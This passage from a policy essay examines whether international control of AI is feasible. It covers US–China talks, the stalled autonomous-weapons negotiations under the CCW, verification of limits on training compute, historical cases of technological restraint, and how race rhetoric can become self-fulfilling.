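Both governments have also given reasons to doubt that they want limits soon. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. American export controls, which Washington kept out of the talks, add to the distrust (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident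 alert system to China*, 2026). The rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the last day of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi met again.

The day after that summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Taken literally, this goes much further than the 2024 nuclear statement, since it would cover every drone and air-defence battery. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, which leaves it unclear what would count as breaking it. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which does not necessarily refer to weapons. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in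 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

One day after Bessent's interview, the United States had a chance to help turn the principle into law. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs, were finishing a conference in Geneva. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), many of them wanted to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

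The talks had started slowly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate to 2013, with informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. A formal expert group followed. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to agree on a legally binding instrument by 2026. A month later the convention's members told the expert group only to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and gave it ten days of meetings a year. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a ban, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this left "little chance of tangible progress" for three years.

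The group produced a draft text and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN committee (United Nations, 2026). In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026. By November the coalition counted 98 states using a looser test, which included any state that supported a binding agreement or was open to one.

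The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Members gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that members had not agreed on a clear mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group now has permission to write an instrument, but the two governments that blocked the treaty can block it again in 2028.

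Under a consensus rule, the least willing member can block an agreement, so the outcome is weak evidence about states in general. The same convention's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had put them into wide use, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that states cannot give up a weapon they could build. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as Canada and others did in the 1990s with the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Most countries have joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not. This approach might help with autonomous weapons, because a widely accepted ban can shame countries outside it. It would be almost useless for frontier models, since nearly all their developers are in the United States and China.

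### Why checking is the hard part

A government that accepts a limit gives something up, so it needs to know that its rivals have done the same. Some limits are easier to check than others. In the 1970s, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. But a drone that waits for a person's approval before it fires may look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference is in software that its owner can change in minutes. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether an officer who approved a strike had thought about it or just clicked a button. Promises of human involvement in military decisions are therefore among the hardest to verify, which may be part of why governments find them easy to make.

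Limits on training are easier to check because training requires physical chips, but satellite images alone aren't enough. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is wide enough to hide three simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. A government relying on photographs could therefore miss large runs even at a site it already knows about, and would need people inside the building to detect them.

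One current plan tries to solve this. Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 study of verification methods, and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold.
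2. Owners move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites.
3. Inspectors count the chips at those sites and check what they are doing.
4. Members ban research that would make powerful AI possible with less compute, or would make cheating harder to detect.

Sixteen undeclared chips are a small risk because, on the assumptions used earlier, they would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Undeclared clusters are a bigger risk because inspectors can check only the sites they know about. The restricted chips that smugglers have reportedly delivered to Chinese buyers could be enough for as many as ten runs of 10^26 operations at once, and their owners have good reason not to declare them.

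The treaty's main weakness is its ban on research. Without the ban, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under the treaty's limit in about two and a half years if methods improve sixfold a year, or in under seven if they improve twofold. The limit therefore holds only if researchers stop finding better methods, and inspectors can't measure that the way they can count chips. A few people can develop an algorithm on a modest number of machines, and a government could hide them much more easily than a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that better methods could undermine the plan and that the political will for it does not exist.

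Repeated inspections can make cheating likely to be discovered even if each inspection has only a modest chance of finding it. For example, if inspectors had a 30% chance each quarter (an invented figure) of discovering a secret year-long project, they would have a 24% chance (0.7^4) of missing it all four times and a 76% chance of catching it. This assumes that each quarter's chance is independent. If the project is somewhere inspectors never look, more inspections won't help, so tips from intelligence agencies and insiders would matter a great deal.

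Inspectors also learn secrets. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to keep it from competitors, and governments would be far more protective of their military projects. Kyle Chan suggested to EconoTimes that the two countries might start by exchanging small amounts of nonsensitive technical information. That would build some trust but verify very little.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed a limit precise enough for anyone to check, and none of the declarations between 2023 and 2026 contains one. The companies' support in September for coordinating with rival governments has not changed that. The verification problem would make an agreement difficult to keep, but the more immediate reason there isn't one is that neither government has asked for it.

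### How the early claims have fared

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Poulos, August 2015: laws can't stop armed robots | Not tested |
| Geist, 2016: an AI arms race is already under way | Borne out |
| Geist, 2016: it is too late to stop it | Not tested |
| Geist, 2016: experts can lay the ground for later agreements | Partly borne out |
| Conn, March 2017: UN discussions will likely lead to negotiations on autonomous weapons | Partly borne out |
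| Stop Killer Robots, November 2023: little chance of tangible progress in three years | Partly borne out |
| UN Secretary-General and ICRC, October 2023: a binding instrument by 2026 | Refuted, if read as a forecast |

Selman isn't in the table because he asked a question and made no forecast. The last entry is a little unfair to the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC, who were urging states to act, not predicting that they would.

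Geist's predictions have held up best. Governments kept competing, and the September dialogue and incident channel are close to what he meant by managing a race. The informal talks he proposed also took place. From October 2023, leading Western and Chinese AI scientists, including Bengio, met several times and signed joint statements on dangers that both countries should avoid. These meetings were meant to prepare for arms-control agreements, which do not exist yet, and nobody can show that the scientists' meetings led to the official talks.

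Poulos's claim that laws could not stop such weapons has not been tested, because no treaty forbids them. He would probably still say that the record supports him, since armies have kept developing them. The earliest likely test is a binding protocol after the expert group finishes in 2028, and that would show only whether a ban works for the countries that joined.

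## Does a failure to control AI show that control was impossible?

A failure to control AI shows that control was impossible only if people with the power to impose it tried hard, kept trying and still failed. Few of the failures since 2015 fit that description. In some cases nobody with that power tried, and in others a government or company introduced a control and then chose to drop it.

### Three explanations for a failed control

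A control may fail because it is infeasible, meaning that it would fail however hard people tried. It may also fail because people didn't try seriously, or because they tried and then changed their minds. AI develops as before in all three cases, so we have to distinguish them by what people did along the way.

| Explanation | What would support it | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | People with money, legal power and time tried several designs, and each failed for a reason that more effort wouldn't fix | One company protecting its model weights from the best state hackers |
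| Not seriously tried | Nobody passed a law, hired staff or set aside money, and those who could have acted declined to | The 2023 call for a pause |
| Reversed by choice | Someone in authority ended the control before it had failed | The American duty to report large training runs |

A reversal is the hardest of these to interpret, because Estlund's definition of ability depends on what happens if people keep trying. If every government that introduced a control later dropped it under pressure from rivals, the control would be infeasible in practice, even though each government chose to drop it. So it matters whether similar controls survive elsewhere. Europe has kept its reporting duty, but it has few leading developers to lose. California is better evidence, because most of the leading American developers are based there and it passed its own law after Washington revoked the federal order.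 The American reversal probably had more to do with a change of president than with AI itself.

### Technologies that people held back

People have often held back from technologies they could have built or used. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, lists about twenty cases. Some were long delays, such as the centuries in which nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Others were deliberate decisions. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

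Maas writes that many people at the time thought such technologies inevitable, and that restraint has been more common than they expected. He quotes none of them, so that part of his case is hard to check. His list also includes cases with different motives. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, failed partly because of their cost, which is little evidence of whether people can resist a profitable technology.

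Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who feared AI but dismissed slowing it down applied a double standard, since they considered designing a perfectly good superintelligence worth a try but coordinating its builders hopeless. She gave examples of valuable technologies that people held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. This also shows that restraint can be a mistake. Without any agreement between them, very different countries have avoided cloning people or editing their genes, and a scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

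The argument depends on how closely these cases resemble AI. Nuclear weapons and geoengineering are two of the most useful comparisons because they differ from AI in different ways.

### Most nuclear weapons programmes ended

Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and says states abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Sweden worked towards a bomb and gave up in the 1960s. South Africa secretly built six, dismantled them, and announced this only in 1993. These cases show that states don't always build the most powerful weapon they can.

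Countries that held back from building nuclear weapons had help. Taiwan and South Korea relied on the United States for their defence, and it pressed both to stop their weapons programmes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors checked that they complied.

The comparison with AI is weakest on cost. A bomb is expensive and earns nothing, so a state that gives it up saves money. AI developers can sell each model they build along the way, so a country that holds back loses income. Maas himself says that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop without yielding a profitable product along the way, and when a single institution controlled the work. Neither is true of AI, which several private companies are developing at once.

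Nuclear weapons and AI are more alike in military value, since both could be decisive in a war. But a small state can rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, while the United States and China have no stronger ally. They are in the same position as the Cold War United States and Soviet Union, which each built tens of thousands of warheads before agreeing to cuts. Nuclear history is therefore fairly good evidence that governments could keep the most capable AI to a few countries, but much weaker evidence that the leading countries would stop developing it.

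Detection is also harder for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". This is only partly right, because inspectors can count chips. But nuclear inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and so how close it is to weapons-grade material. Counting chips doesn't show how close the models running on them are to being dangerous.

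### Nobody has cooled the planet

Geoengineering is a better test of whether countries will hold back from something cheap. The best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It estimates benefits of roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century, and at least tens of billions for a large country. On those figures, a large country could gain several times its costs by acting alone.

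No country has deployed geoengineering, though no worldwide treaty forbids it. According to AI Impacts, governments don't know enough about the risks, and opponents have kept them from finding out. Most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. This supports Grace's view that coordination doesn't have to look like a world government, since scientists' disapproval was enough to hold geoengineering back.

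The temptation may be smaller than it looks, though. Nobody knows how bad the side effects would be, and a government might reasonably stay away for that reason alone. There are also large differences from AI:

- **Benefits.** Nobody can sell a cooler planet, so no company loses revenue when research stops. A reader commenting on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* makes a similar point about nuclear power, whose benefits take far longer to arrive than those of AI. A developer can train a model, release it within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.
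- **Military value.** Cooling the planet gives a country no obvious advantage over an enemy.
- **Detection.** Other governments would quickly notice aircraft releasing millions of tonnes of particles.
- **Timing.** Opponents stopped geoengineering before anyone knew how to do it well. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can prevent the spread of an existing one.

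The last difference matters a great deal for open-weight models that are already public, but less than it seems for the newest models, because preventing a model more capable than any existing one is still preventing an invention.

### Why abandoned technologies are easy to miss

Maas argues that people probably underestimate how often restraint works, partly because the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed are famous, while designs that nobody built are obscure at best. Governments may have dropped other projects without leaving any public record.

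Restraint can look much rarer than it was if historians remember the technologies people built better than the ones they abandoned. Suppose, with invented figures, that people considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40. If historians remember 90% of those built and 25% of those abandoned, they will recall 54 that were built and 10 that were abandoned. Restraint will seem to have happened in 16% of cases (10 of the 64 remembered), when it actually happened in 40%.

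People also misread why states give up weapons. When a state abandons a promising weapon because of risk or a treaty, people can easily say later that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. This is sometimes true, but saying it about every abandoned technology makes the claim that development is inevitable impossible to disprove, because every case of restraint then counts as a technical failure.

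The lists are also biased in the opposite direction, because Maas and Grace were looking for restraint, and a determined search will find doubtful cases. Weaving went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, until 1733, because nobody had thought of it rather than because anyone held back. The cases that bear on AI are those where someone powerful wanted the technology, had a realistic way to get it, and held back. AI Impacts set up its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to collect cases of roughly this kind, where the feared harm would have fallen on others.

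### Can a prediction of failure bring it about?

A forecast that nobody will accept limits on AI may change what people do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished talk of an AI race from an actual race and warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They wanted people to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation. In a passage quoted in *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, they argue that developers of self-driving cars would all benefit from pooling their accident data, and that recognising such shared needs could help dispel the story of a race.

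Later writers have gone further. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a US–China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The argument needs five premises:

1. Influential people say that nobody can stop the race to build AI.
2. People who could limit AI believe them.
3. Because they believe it, they build faster and reject limits.
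4. Rivals notice and do the same.
5. Control fails, although it would have had a fair chance without the talk.

Talk of an AI race has been common. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how people describe AI, found that the Americans who most often used competition to motivate action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

It is harder to show that the listeners believed what they were told. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. By the Biden years, though, officials were telling reporters that everything they did on AI was meant to keep China from winning.

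In a 2015 email, Altman claimed that nobody could stop AI and then proposed building it. Among governments, though, talk of a race helped to produce one of the strongest controls on AI, the limits on chip sales to China, because people who believe they are in a race also want to slow their rival down. Companies have used the same talk against controls at home. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

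The claim that rivals copy each other has the least evidence. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and that its government hasn't gathered the country's compute into one project. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American talk of a race since 2017 has not yet drawn the Chinese government into one, though it may have weakened those in China who want limits. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that an American plan beginning with a "race to achieve global dominance" made it hard to argue for safety rules.

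### When expectations matter

A simple model in Grace's essay helps to show when the fifth premise would be true. Two countries each have ten units of wealth. Building advanced AI costs one unit. If only one country builds it and the world survives, that country takes the other's ten. If either builds it, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed. One country's average gain or loss is then:

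| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −6 | −1 |
| It holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to build if both expect restraint, but both should build if they expect a race. If a country thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will build, it loses two units on average whether it builds or holds back. Any higher chance is enough to make building the better choice. Someone who persuades each government that the other will never stop can therefore start a race that neither wanted.

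The result changes if the chance of destruction is below 45%, because a country then gains by building even if it is sure that its rival won't. Talk of a race makes no difference in that case, since both would build anyway. Above 90%, neither country should build, whatever it expects the other to do.

These figures are invented, and Grace warns that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction counts as ten times as bad as losing everything to a rival, the lower boundary falls from 45% to about 8%. She reports that the median AI researcher surveyed put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%, close to that boundary. Governments that think the danger is tiny would race without talking. People who agree about the politics but disagree about the danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether talk matters.

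### Would competition have done the same without the talk?

There is a strong case that competitive pressure would have driven the AI race even without rhetoric about it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the race to companies and countries that feel they must build quickly to survive. Google would have wanted a model as good as GPT-4 even if nobody had mentioned China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement that it aimed to lead the field. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) criticized race thinking but said that a race had long been established in practice.

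The atomic bomb is evidence for both sides. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) says that the United States built it partly out of fear that Nazi Germany was doing the same. Germany never came close, so an exaggerated fear helped to produce a real bomb. But the Americans continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested their bomb that July, so the project no longer depended on the fear that had helped to start it.

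In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed pacing while competition between them continued, which offers a rough way to separate the effect of talk from that of competition. The lack of a visible slowdown since then is weak evidence after so few weeks, but it fits the view that commercial pressure matters more than what people say about it. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for the companies doing it, whether or not they call themselves racers. She may be right about their interests, but companies that misjudge their interests will still race.

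Talk of an AI race probably affected regulation more than development. A company with many competitors has reason to keep developing AI whether or not its leaders think development is inevitable. A legislator deciding whether to require audits isn't competing for customers, and a persuasive claim that China won't stop can change their vote. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that technology companies exaggerate competitive fears to sway legislators. The companies would gain from doing so, though this doesn't show that the fears are false. So fatalism better explains why governments rarely tried to control AI than why companies kept developing it.

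### The opposite mistake

Believing that control is easy can also do harm, because it may lead people to settle for weak measures. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulation replaced them, but three years later Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models. By 2026, the American threshold of 10^26 operations missed some of the best models, though it had looked like a simple way to cover dangerous ones. California's governor was right to worry about false security, although a flawed rule that officials can update may still be better than none.

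Grace leaned towards this mistake in places. She guessed, admittedly without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would bring a decent slowdown. The leaders of several of the most important companies have now said they are convinced, but no slowdown has followed. She also argued that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, since clumsy rules slow things down all the time. Clumsy orders did take ChatGPT off the market in Italy and Claude Fable 5 off the market everywhere. But training continued, and a rule that blocks products without restricting training could leave developers with stronger models that nobody outside the companies can see.

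Past examples of restraint can lead to the same overconfidence. Someone who quotes only Maas's list of abandoned weapons could miss his warning that restraint for AI would not be easy.

Weak measures also distort later judgements about whether control is possible. When a company drops a promise that no law enforced, or a threshold misses a model because it wasn't updated, people can point to another real failure of control, even though a stronger measure might have worked.
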